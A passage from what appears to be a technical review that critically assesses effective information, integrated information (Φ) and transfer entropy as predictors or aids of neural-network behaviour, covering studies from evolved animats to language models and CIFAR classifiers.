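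The software package documented in torch-foresight's *Effective Information* uses the same name for a different quantity, which it computes without injecting noise. It turns each unit's outgoing weights into a probability distribution and measures how far these distributions differ, on average, from their mean. This takes very little compute. In the documentation's example, a network with no hidden layers, this version of EI grows quickly at first, decays, levels off, and then rises slowly as the network overfits. This last rise would make it a more promising warning sign than the flat curves of the 2020 study, but a single example can't show whether it is reliable. Because the two versions can behave differently, a claim about "EI during overfitting" is ambiguous unless it specifies the formula.

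### Noise and real inputs

Uniform noise is also unlike anything a classifier normally receives. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, whereas independent random pixels look like television static. Noise injected into a hidden layer can likewise create combinations of activations that no image would produce. The layer could transmit those combinations much better or worse than the ones it receives from real images.

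Marrow and colleagues see the noise as an advantage because they consider it an unbiased sample of everything a layer could receive, and so a guide to how the network handles data unlike its training set. But the new data that matter in practice, such as digits in unfamiliar handwriting, usually resemble the training data far more than they resemble noise.

Whether sensitivity goes with higher or lower test error can depend on the kind of disturbance. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares many image-network architectures on two kinds of sensitivity. Test error tended to be higher in networks whose output changed more when an image was smoothly deformed, but lower in those whose output changed more when noise was added. Sensitivity to deformation relative to sensitivity to noise correlated most strongly with test error. EI has lacked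 this sort of comparison with test error, and the result suggests that a single score based on noise would miss relevant information about how networks respond to deformation.

### Causal emergence and the dispute over uniform interventions

The argument about uniform noise is older than its use on neural networks. It began with causal emergence, a theory that Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi put forward in 2013. They considered systems that move between n possible states, with fixed probabilities for each move. For such a system,

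EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if a uniformly random start makes all next states equally likely, and 1 if every state leads to the same next state. This original version of degeneracy can't be negative, unlike the version for layers. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser description of the system, which lumps several states together, has a higher EI than the detailed one.

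In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the result comes from a choice of normalization. His example, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. With a uniformly random start, the system ends in state 1 seven times out of eight, and EI is 0.54 bits. If states 1 to 7 are grouped as A and state 8 is called B, then A leads to A and B leads to B. With A and B equally likely at the start, EI is 1 bit, so the coarse description seems to contain more causal information than the detailed one.

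The two calculations use different starting probabilities. If the eight states are equally likely, A has a probability of 7/8, not 1/2. With that probability, the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits, and the emergence disappears. Aaronson argues that the comparison should use compatible distributions, in which case the full state always predicts at least as well as a summary of it. Hoel wrote a response, and Aaronson stood by the criticism.

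Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, gave a longer reply. They compared three ways to choose the starting states:

- The observed distribution weights states by how often the system visits them. Comolatti and Hoel object that a light switch would then have more or less causal power over its bulb depending on how often people used it.
- The uniform distribution avoids this, but they concede that it "can lead to absurdity" if taken literally. Suppose a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. If all alternatives count equally, the plant also died because the Queen of England didn't water it.
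- A local distribution covers only states close to the actual one. They recommend this as a compromise.

Comolatti and Hoel then applied a dozen measures of causation to a small model system. Every measure showed causal emergence under some conditions, and the choice of distribution seldom mattered. The exception was overall EI under the observed distribution, the case Aaronson had pointed to. They conclude that EI is a conservative measure of emergence.

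They still defend uniform interventions for models already restricted to sensible possibilities, and give neuronal connections as an example. That defence is weaker for a trained network because, although its connections are restricted enough, its possible activation patterns include a great many that never occur. A local distribution would suit the problem better, with small changes made around the activation values that real inputs produce.

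*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory and stopped relying on EI. One version of the new score is determinism minus degeneracy, without the factor log₂ n. Hoel argues that EI missed real cases of emergence. For example, a system might have eight states in two groups of four, with each state jumping at random to any member of its own group. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the old theory, even though grouping the states removes all the randomness. The new score rises from 0.33 for the states to 1 for the groups.

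Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each scale. Otherwise, he argues, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. But the new theory can also detect emergence when the starting probabilities at the two scales are compatible. In Aaronson's example, both descriptions then carry 0.54 bits. The new score divides this by the most each description could carry, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two, so it rises from 0.18 for the eight-state description to 0.54 for the two-state one. This gain comes entirely from dividing by a smaller maximum, so anyone who shared Aaronson's complaint about normalization could repeat it here.

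### Tests since 2020

No published study appears to have tested layer EI on a larger network or compared it with test error across many networks. Hoel's 2025 paper cites only the 2020 study for changes in EI as networks learn, and mentions AI interpretability as a possible future use of the revised theory. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extended that theory to cover all of a system's scales at once, also without testing it on trained classifiers. The obstacle is partly practical, because a layer of 256 units with 8 bins per unit has about 10²³¹ joint states.

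Other researchers have used EI as a training goal. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) presents a method that learns a simplified model of a changing system, such as recorded brain activity, while maximizing the model's EI. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey co-written by several of the method's developers, reports that maximizing EI made the method generalize better. This is more encouraging for EI than anything in the 2020 experiments, because the method deliberately increases EI. However, the EI here describes the simplified model's rule for getting from one state to the next, so the result doesn't show that the EI of a classifier's layers would predict how well the classifier generalizes.

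*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation between causal emergence and generalization, but it measures emergence with Ψ instead of EI.

The closest recent work on influence between layers, *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (Lee, 2026), uses a gentler intervention than EI. Lee trained 512 five-layer networks on modular addition with each of two optimizers. At many points in training, Lee copied a network, changed one layer's weights by roughly a tenth of their overall size, and trained the copy alongside the original. Early in training, the other layers responded weakly and in no stable order. Late in training, the changed layer's neighbours responded most in almost every network trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and in more than nine out of ten trained with the other. Unlike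 EI, which measures how layers pass on signals, this experiment measures how they affect one another's learning. It avoids both of EI's main difficulties, because the changes stay close to the trained weights and the measurement doesn't require counting joint states.

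## Integrated information: from evolved agents to language models

Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much information a system would lose if it were cut at its weakest point, whereas effective information measures how much gets through a layer. Φ comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi proposed in 2004 as an account of consciousness. Researchers have directly tested whether Φ predicts what a network does, mostly on very small networks. This question is separate from whether Φ has anything to do with consciousness.

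### How to compute Φ

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, used a version that needs only a record of which units were on or off at each time step. It works as follows:

1. List every way of dividing the units into two or more separate parts.
2. For each division, compute the loss: Σ H(part at t | same part at t+1) − H(whole at t | whole at t+1). This is the extra uncertainty about the earlier state when each part's past has to be worked out from that part's present alone.
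3. Find the division with the smallest loss, after scaling for the size of the parts. (Without the scaling, the search would almost always just split off a single unit.)
4. Φ is the unscaled loss for that division.
5. Repeat this for every subset of the units. The subset with the highest Φ is the "main complex".

Edlund and colleagues call the loss "effective information", but it uses the states that the network actually visits, not uniform noise.

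For example, a system might have three units, A, B and C, whose eight joint states are equally likely. At each step, A takes B's previous value, B takes A's, and C keeps its own.

| Division | Loss |
|---|---|
| A, and B with C | 2 bits |
| B, and A with C | 2 bits |
| C, and A with B | 0 bits |
| A, B and C all separate | 2 bits |

Separating A from B loses 2 bits of information because each stores the other's past state. Separating C from them loses none, so Φ for the three units is zero. A and B on their own have a Φ of 2 bits and form the main complex. If all three units kept their own values, the network would still carry 3 bits from one step to the next, but Φ would be zero for every subset.

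Φ is hard to compute because the number of ways to divide a network grows so quickly with its size. Three units have only four divisions, but 10 units have about 116,000, 12 units have 4.2 million and 16 units have more than 10 billion. Edlund and colleagues put the figure for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷. One shortcut, atomic Φ, skips the search and treats every unit as its own part.

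The theory itself now uses a causal Φ, which is even harder to compute. It depends on what the units would do in every possible state, not just the observed ones. The calculation first finds the "concepts", which are units or groups of units whose causes and effects within the system do not reduce to those of their parts. It then replaces the connections across a cut with noise and measures how much the whole set of concepts changes. *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm* (Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares, 2022) gives the computing time as proportional to n × 53ⁿ for n units, so going from four units to five takes about 66 times as long. Versions of the theory also differ in how they measure the change, so a value of Φ means little unless the version is stated.

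The time-series and causal versions can disagree. Suppose two units copy the same outside coin flip at every step, with a new flip each time. Neither unit affects the other, so cutting between them changes nothing and causal Φ is zero. But the formula in step 2 gives 1 bit. Each unit's present state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its own past, for a total of 2 bits, while the pair's present state leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair's past because the two units are always equal.

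### Agents in a maze

Edlund and colleagues evolved the brains of simulated agents called animats. Each brain had 12 on/off units (six sensors, two motors and four internal units). The animat had to pass through a long series of walls, each with one door. In each doorway, it received one bit indicating whether the next door lay to the right. The bit disappeared as soon as the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember it to take the shortest route. Genomes specified the brains' wiring and logic, and fitter animats left more offspring. The researchers carried out 64 separate runs of 50,000 generations each.

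The researchers took one animat from near the end of each run, tested it on mazes it had never encountered, and compared its fitness with six measures.

| Measure | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.94 |
| Atomic Φ | 0.78 |
| Dependence among the units at a single moment | 0.78 |
| Information from the sensors to the motors one step later | 0.63 |
| Information the whole network carries over one step, minus what each unit carries alone | 0.55 |
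| Information the whole network carries over one step | 0.34 |

Φ clearly beat five simpler measures, a stronger result than the information-plane studies or the 2020 study of EI achieved. But all five were information measures too, and the runs suggest that disabling units one at a time would have produced much of the ranking without any search over partitions. The runs fell into two groups, one above 70% of the maximum fitness and one below about 60%. Edlund and colleagues disabled units this way and found that every animat in the upper group used the door bit, but only one in the lower group did.

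Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 new runs. Across runs, the correlation between Φ and fitness was 0.79 instead of 0.94. Along a single line of ancestors within a run, the correlation averaged 0.69 and varied widely.

They proposed a weaker relationship that fits the data better. Each level of fitness had a minimum Φ, which rose with fitness, but no maximum. The simulation did not penalize extra complexity, so animats could accumulate it without getting better at the maze. A nearly optimal animat that the researchers designed by hand had a Φ of only 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness. On this account, a very low Φ is a reason to expect poor navigation, but a high Φ is of little use for predicting how well an animat navigates.

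All four measures in the study, not only Φ, had a rising minimum. They included the information that the whole network carries over one step, whose correlation was only 0.34 in 2011. The minimum was sharpest for Φ, but Joshi, Tononi and Koch judged this from the plots. Sensor-to-motor information, which takes much less computation than Φ, supports the same kind of forecast.

They also switched off selection in animats that had already evolved, by choosing parents at random. Within 1,000 generations the highest fitness fell from 91% to 0.03% and Φ collapsed too, so selection had been maintaining both. This is weak evidence for Φ in particular, because mutation without selection would probably sharply reduce almost any measure of brain organization.

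Supporters of the theory have sometimes overstated these results. *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* cites the maze studies for a "monotonic relationship", in which better adapted animats have higher integrated information. In those studies, the minimum integrated information rose with adaptation but there was no maximum, so a better adapted animat could have less of it than a worse adapted one.

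### Tasks that need more memory

If Φ reflects how much a brain must combine present input with memory, it should matter more in tasks that need more memory. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested this with causal Φ in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. Their animats had two sensors, two motors and at most four internal units, and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes while avoiding others. In the easiest task, a single reading of the sensors could be enough to tell the sizes apart, because only the larger block could cover both sensors at once. The hardest task required memory of at least three time steps. Each task had 50 runs of 60,000 generations. The last three columns below give the average rank correlation with fitness within a run.

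| Sizes to catch / avoid | Average final fitness | Φ | Units in the main complex | Concepts in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1 / 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 4 / 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 3 and 6 / 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The correlation for Φ rose with the demand for memory, as the theory predicted, but a count of concepts correlated more strongly in every task. Counting concepts requires a causal analysis, but not the further step of cutting the whole system. The number of units in the main complex correlated about as strongly as Φ, which suggests that the exact value of Φ adds little. Only units on feedback loops can belong to a main complex, so counting the units on such loops in the wiring diagram would be a natural baseline and would take almost no computing.

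Perfect performance did not require integration in the easier tasks. Animats mastered the first task in 13 runs, and in seven of those they ended with a Φ of zero. In one of the seven, the animats evolved an integrated brain and then lost the integration, at which point their fitness jumped. In the second task, 6 of the 22 perfect animats had a Φ of zero. In the hardest task, however, all eight animats that exceeded 90% fitness had a positive Φ, and the highest fitness without integration was 89.8%. Albantakis and colleagues don't rule out a perfect solution to this task with zero Φ, although none evolved in their runs.

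Later work with groups of animats found only a coarse relationship between Φ and reliability. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reported a significant difference in Φ between the most and least reliable evolutionary setups. The differences among the rest were not significant, with 30 simulations of each setup and a wide spread of values.

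### Rewarding Φ during evolution

All of these studies measured Φ in animats that evolution had selected for something else. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, acted on the measure instead. They multiplied an animat's usual fitness score by a bonus:

fitness = 1.1^performance × (measure / its maximum + 1)

Schossau and colleagues tried eight measures, one at a time, with 128 runs of 10,000 generations for each. An animat could at most double its score by having a high value of the measure being tried. This was meant to preserve mutations that improve the brain before they affect behaviour. One task was to catch blocks, and the other was to produce a random-looking sequence of 0s and 1s using only deterministic logic.

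Rewarding atomic Φ helped in both tasks compared with otherwise identical evolution that rewarded performance alone, which is the best evidence that raising a version of Φ can be useful. But in block catching, the biggest improvements came from rewarding genome length, a very simple measure, and sparse connections. A longer genome gives evolution more room to add logic gates. Rewarding sparseness was less dependable, because it hurt performance on the random-number task. Rewarding either of two measures of how well the sensors predict later sensor or motor states made perfect animats rarer in both tasks.

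When Schossau and colleagues rewarded atomic Φ without rewarding performance, it had only a very small effect on random-number generation. So the bonus helped evolution towards a goal but worked poorly in place of one. They recommend measures of the wiring, in particular graph diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two units. These measures take far less computing than atomic Φ, which has to be recalculated from the activity of every agent, and graph diameter also improved performance in both tasks.

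### The same behaviour with and without Φ

There is a limit to what any of these correlations can establish. Suppose a recurrent network has 12 units and runs for 300 time steps, as the maze animats did in 2013. Anyone can turn it into a feedforward network:

1. Make a copy of all the units for each time step.
2. Wherever one unit affected another at the next step, connect it to the other unit in the next copy.
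3. Feed each step's sensor readings into that step's copy, and read the motor commands from the motors in the same copy.

The new network gives the same commands as the old one for any sequence of readings up to 300 steps long. It needs up to 3,600 units instead of 12, but signals now travel only forwards. The theory's cut removes influence in one direction, and this network has no backward influence to remove, so its causal Φ is zero. Adrien Doerig and colleagues called this the unfolding argument in 2019 and used it against the theory as an account of consciousness. The basic idea appears earlier in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which describes an example by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch in which a small system with positive Φ has a larger feedforward equivalent with none.

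Two networks can produce the same outputs, and therefore the same test scores and mistakes, while one has a positive Φ and the other has a Φ of zero. Predicting behaviour from Φ therefore also requires knowing something about which networks evolution or training tends to produce.

(The time-series version escapes the letter of the argument. If one unit gets a fresh coin flip at each step and a second unit copies it one step later, the formula gives 1 bit, although the signal goes only one way. The copied coin flips above show why that is not much of an advantage.)

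A mismatch can also arise without unrolling a network. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, paired small systems of on/off units with a basic computer that simulates them exactly. By the theory's criteria, the computer is not equivalent to the system it simulates, even though both do the same thing, and this holds whatever the simulated system does. Supporters of the theory accept this, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that what a system does can be dissociated from its causal structure.

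On performance, they reply that real brains lack the resources for 3,600 units where 12 would do. Albantakis and Tononi (2015) argue in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* that animats with high Φ outperformed the others because integrated brains fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. The hardest block-catching task supports this, since the animats had to remember several time steps with only four internal units. The argument is reasonable, and researchers could test it by giving the animats more internal units, which should weaken the link between Φ and fitness if it is right.

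### Proxies in language models

A language model has many units, and it also fails to meet the other conditions for using causal Φ. A transformer is feedforward, so a single pass through it has a causal Φ of zero however well the model performs. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure, whatever software it was running. Measuring the hardware instead therefore wouldn't help predict how a particular program will behave.

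Researchers have therefore built proxies from the sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each new token becomes part of the next input, which provides a kind of feedback over time. (Other groups have split the time-series version into redundant and synergistic parts and used it to look for a "synergistic core" in these models.)

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, computed a time-series proxy for Φ while training GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. The proxy is the mutual information between the text so far and the next token, minus the information that two parts of the system carry separately. It correlated strongly with perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

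This was almost bound to happen. Miyanishi and Mitani show that when Φ is large, the subtracted part becomes negligible and

Φ ≈ H(next token) − log(perplexity)

If the entropy of the next token stays about the same, the proxy falls as log perplexity rises, with a slope of −1. The measured slope was −0.92. The paper also reports that the proxy predicts perplexity in a statistical test usually used for forecasting, but the test had no time lag, so it doesn't show that Φ gives any advance warning. The measured values of Φ were also negative, which violates the assumption behind the approximation. The proxy has yet to predict anything that perplexity, the obvious baseline, doesn't.

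Jingkai Li (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* Using two versions of the theory, Li estimated Φ from language models' activations on theory-of-mind tests, which require working out what another person believes or intends, and checked whether the estimates reflected differences in test performance. As a control, Li analysed the representations of the same stretches of text without computing Φ. The Φ estimates showed no statistically significant sign of the differences in performance. Because of the control, this negative result is more informative than a strong correlation with perplexity.

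### Training on an intrinsic-information reward

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, trained models to increase a quantity from integrated information theory. They used Li's method of turning text into a system of on/off units. They compressed the model's activations for each token to a few numbers, then replaced each number with 1 if it was above the average and 0 if it was below. They then counted how often one pattern of 0s and 1s followed another to get a table of transition probabilities. The table records correlations between successive tokens, and they assumed the "causal" structure by treating all the units as connected to one another.

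With their computing resources, they could use Φ itself as a reward only for systems of up to three units, and it brought little benefit in preliminary tests. They switched to "intrinsic information", an ingredient of Φ that requires no cuts. For a token's pattern and a neighbouring pattern, it is roughly

p × log(p / p̄)

where p is the probability of the neighbour given the current pattern and p̄ is its average probability over all possible current patterns. The score is high when each token's pattern points clearly to the one before it and the one after it.

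Their main experiment used a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. They added the new reward to an ordinary reward for correct answers and tested the trained model on mathematics problems (MATH-500), a number puzzle (Countdown) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Training | Accuracy: MATH-500 / Countdown / GPQA | Average tokens: MATH-500 / Countdown / GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 89% / 30% / 17% | 2,831 / 1,189 / 5,753 |
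| Reward for correct answers | 90% / 37% / 40% | 2,930 / 2,283 / 5,172 |
| Reward for low-entropy answers | 92% / 43% / 38% | 2,889 / 3,123 / 6,142 |
| Correct answers plus intrinsic information, 4 units | 89% / 35% / 23% | 2,248 / 1,078 / 3,988 |
| Correct answers plus intrinsic information, 5 units | 89% / 30% / 23% | 2,059 / 1,068 / 4,846 |

Adding the intrinsic-information reward shortened answers on all three tests, but it cut accuracy on GPQA from 40% to 23% compared with the model rewarded only for correct answers. That model is the fairer baseline because it differs only in lacking the added reward. Akbari and colleagues emphasize that answers became up to 31% shorter while accuracy stayed close to the base model's, but the base model had not had the extra training.

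The shortening may have little to do with cause and effect, because short answers could earn a high score by chance. Four units have 16 possible patterns and five have 32. In a short answer, many patterns appear only once, so each seems to lead with certainty to the pattern that followed it. If chance explains the shortening, answers should shrink most when the table comes from a single answer and least when it pools many. This happened in the preliminary experiments, on a smaller model. Answers shrank by about 60% with a separate table for each answer and by over 30% with one table per question, but grew by 5% with one table for a whole batch of questions.

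Akbari and colleagues note that answer length affects how much data goes into the table, but they don't test this explanation. They also don't compare their method with a reward that penalizes length, although they cite several. A length penalty needs no table of transitions, and tuning one to produce equally short answers would show whether intrinsic information preserves more accuracy.

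## Transfer entropy: tracing which unit influences which

Integrated information gives one score to a whole system. Transfer entropy (TE) is computed for one pair of units at a time, in one direction, so a researcher could in principle use it to map which units influence which. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000, and neuroscientists now use it widely. For a source X and a target Y,

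TE(X→Y) = H(Y's next state | Y's past) − H(Y's next state | Y's past, X's past)

The first term is the uncertainty about Y's next state given only Y's history. The second is the uncertainty that remains when X's history is also known. TE is therefore the number of bits by which knowing X's history reduces uncertainty about Y's next state.

Suppose X is a fresh coin flip at every step and Y copies it one step later. TE is 1 bit from X to Y and 0 bits from Y to X. Suppose instead that both units alternate between 0 and 1. Each predicts the other perfectly, but TE is zero in both directions because each unit's own past predicts it just as well.

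### Logic gates

TE considers one source at a time, which is a problem when two sources act together. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) calculates TE for all 16 possible two-input gates, using fair coin flips as inputs.

| Gates | TE from each input (bits) | Entropy of the output (bits) | Shortfall (bits) |
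|---|---|---|---|
| XOR and its opposite | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, OR and six variants | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Four gates that copy or reverse one input | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two gates with a constant output | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like mutual information, TE misses both connections to an XOR gate. It detects both connections to an AND gate, but the two values add up to 0.19 bits less than the information the inputs provide together. If an XOR gate's output is also one of its inputs, TE conditions on that input as part of the target's past and attributes the whole bit to the other input.

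Computing TE from both inputs jointly would recover the missing information. But the number of groups of sources grows quickly with the size of the network, and estimating TE from a group takes more data than estimating it from a single source.

### A test against known wiring

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then checked how much these errors matter in circuits that do something useful. They evolved digital brains of 16 on/off neurons, connected by two-input gates, for two tasks. In motion detection, a brain received two successive snapshots from a pair of neighbouring sensors and had to report movement in one direction, the other, or neither. In sound localization, a signal reached two "ears" at slightly different times, and the brain had to pick which of five directions it came from. They evolved 100 populations for each task over 10,000 generations. These runs produced 98 perfect circuits for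 motion detection and 71 for sound localization.

They disabled the gates one by one to find which ones each brain needed. From the types of those gates, they calculated that TE would miss at least 1.33 bits per brain in motion detection and capture 3.31. In sound localization, it would miss at least 2.39 bits and capture 3.95. These shortfalls are 29% and 38% of the respective totals.

Next they computed TE from recordings of the working brains. The conditions were far better than in any study of living brains because the recordings had no noise, covered every neuron and included every possible trial. Each neuron's next state also depended only on the network's current state, so one step of history was enough. The researchers determined the true connections from the gates and a table of all 65,536 possible brain states. They counted any TE above zero as a detected connection.

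| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections (calculated from the rates) | about 19 | about 27 |
| Real connections detected | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Hit rate | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False alarms | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Share of detected connections that were real | 46% | 38% |

False alarms outnumbered hits, even at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, because real connections were rare. Sixteen neurons make 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's possible effect on itself. In motion detection, only about 19 of these pairs were connected, leaving 237 unconnected. Finding 70% of the 19 and wrongly flagging 6.4% of the 237 gives about 13 hits and 15 false alarms. The imbalance would be worse in a large, sparsely connected network.

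TE was still much better than guessing. A pair chosen at random would be a real connection about 7% of the time in motion detection and 10% in sound localization. Counting only larger values of TE as connections reduces false alarms but misses more real connections. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did not compare TE with a simpler measure, such as the correlation between one neuron's state and another's state one step later.

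Some of the false connections ran opposite to the only possible direction of influence. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that repeating signals can produce these by accident. A shared source can also produce false connections. Suppose a sensor's random signal reaches neuron B after one step and neuron C, by a different route, after two. B's state then predicts C's next state perfectly, and TE from B to C is 1 bit even though B has no connection to C.

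### Trends that look like influence

Learning creates another kind of false connection, because a system that learns changes over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by trial and error to play two repeated games. They then paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. They used a standard test of significance, comparing each TE value with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the source's history. Over whole training runs, TE was significant in 100% of 2,000 pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

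The agents began by acting at random and explored less and less as they learned. In one game, an agent cooperated about half the time at first and about 1% of the time by the end. If agent A has just cooperated, training is probably still at an early stage, so agent B is more likely to cooperate next. Shuffling A's history removes this clue about the stage of training, so the real history looks informative by comparison.

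Analysing only the last third of training reduced the false-positive rate to 3.05% in one game and 11.8% in the other. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling the history only within short blocks of training time, which gave rates of 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the 5% the test should produce by chance. This version also detected 82.5% and 89.0% of the real links they planted at one strength. But its false-positive rate rose to 9.80% when a game had four learning agents instead of one.

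The units of a neural network also drift during training, so TE computed over training needs a similar control. Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, computed TE between the parts of a tensor network (a type of model borrowed from quantum physics) responsible for different classes. They report directed links on a clothing-image task, where the model showed grokking (delayed improvement on test data), and only weak ones on a satellite-image task, where it overfitted. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that TE predicts the improvement. Parts that change together over training could also appear linked for the same reason as the agents that never met.

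### Using transfer entropy in training

Other researchers have used TE to change networks, which could provide stronger evidence than mapping their connections. Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017) added feedback to AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 photographs and computed TE from units in earlier layers to units in later ones. Where the average TE fell below a threshold, they added a weak connection from the later unit to the earlier one. This connection was stronger when more layers separated the two units.

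Accuracy rose from 85.50% to 94.62% without further training of the weights. It reached only 87.1% when all the feedback connections had the same small strength, and 88.0% when the forward connections were strengthened instead. Shuffling the feedback strengths reduced accuracy to 18.3%. The placement of the feedback therefore mattered, but these controls do not show that TE was needed to choose it. Units far apart tend to have low TE, so the rule favoured long-range connections and made them the strongest. A rule based only on layer position might have done as well. Herzog and colleagues also report computing TE on the complete data set, sorted by label, so the test images appear to have helped determine the feedback.

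Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, built TE into the training algorithm instead. They multiplied the usual change to each weight by (1 − TE), with TE computed between the two units the weight connects. Over ten runs, the modified network needed an average of 62 epochs to learn XOR, and the ordinary one needed about 250. (The paper gives 349.9 for the ordinary network, but no run lasted more than 300 epochs.) However, both networks used a learning rate of 0.025, and the ordinary one generally learned faster at about 0.1.

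They also used ten standard data sets and chose the learning rate to suit the ordinary network. The modified network needed fewer epochs on all ten and was more accurate on six. Its biggest advantage in accuracy was on a data set of glass samples, where it scored 52.5% and the ordinary network scored 35.8%. But the epoch counts leave out an earlier stage of training that computed the TE values, so they understate the total work.

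A more basic problem is that some of the reported TE values are impossible. The researchers converted each unit's output to on or off, and TE between two on/off series must lie between 0 and 1 bit, but they report negative values and values as large as 6. A value of 6 would multiply a weight change by −5 and push the weight in the wrong direction. The faster training was therefore not due to TE as the formula defines it. The researchers mention a control that used one fixed value for every connection, which amounts to changing the learning rate, but give no figures for it.

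The same three researchers moved to larger image classifiers in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024). To limit the computation, they used TE only between the last two layers. They measured how long each network took to reach a target accuracy.

| Data set and target accuracy | Epochs, with TE / without | Seconds per epoch, with TE / without | Total seconds, with TE / without |
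|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 98% | 5 / 6 | 2,110 / 81 | 10,550 / 492 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), 97% | 23 / 28 | 71 / 41 | 1,720 / 1,162 |
| STL-10 (photographs), 98% | 5 / 7 | 28 / 7 | 128 / 53 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 94% | 9 / 11 | 512 / 491 | 4,587 / 5,369 |
| USPS (handwritten digits), 99% | 3 / 3 | 376 / 33 | 1,138 / 102 |

TE reduced the number of epochs on four of the five data sets but shortened training time only on SVHN, by about 15%. On CIFAR-10, training with TE took 21 times as long. The reported accuracies are surprisingly high. The ordinary network reached 97.58% on CIFAR-10 after five epochs, whereas the best of the much more complex networks that Herzog and colleagues listed in 2017 reached 96.53%. The paper describes its accuracies as test results, but they may have been measured on the training images.

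### What counts as time in a classifier

TE needs a past and a future, but a feedforward classifier has no memory. It processes each image separately. In these training studies, the "next" state of a unit is its output for the next image, and Moldovan and colleagues shuffled the images at the start of every epoch. The consequence for a network with fixed weights is as follows:

1. The outputs of units X and Y for an image depend only on that image.
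2. If the images come in an independent random order, one image provides no information about the next.
3. Y's past therefore doesn't help predict Y's next output, and neither does X's. Both terms in the formula equal H(Y).
4. TE is zero in both directions, however strongly X influences Y.

X's output for one image affects Y's output for the same image, not for the next. Comparing the two outputs for the same image would give ordinary mutual information, which is the same in both directions. The direction of influence would then have to come from the wiring diagram, which the researchers already have.

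Estimates can still be above zero. Two independent units that are each on half the time will show about 0.014 bits of TE on average in a series of 100 images, because the sample is small. Moldovan and colleagues used series of 90 to 4,000 images in the larger classifiers, and chose the cut-off between on and off so that TE would be similar in size to the learning rate of 0.01. Chance alone could produce values of that size in the shorter series. Changes in the weights during training could increase the estimates further, as in the learning agents.

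Herzog and colleagues kept the weights fixed and analysed one category of image at a time. Their average TE in the ordinary network was 0.8, close to the maximum for on/off series. If the images within a category were in no particular order, the true TE should have been close to zero, so their calculation probably measured something other than TE.

In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024), Moldovan and colleagues used TE instead of mutual information to track layers during training. On the larger data sets, the TE curve closely followed the training loss. They attribute much of the TE curve's early variation to the shuffling of the images. Even if the curve is reliable, the training loss already provides the same information without extra computation.

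These objections don't apply to recurrent networks, because their units affect one another's later states. In a language model, the order of words in a text could serve as time.

### Information relays

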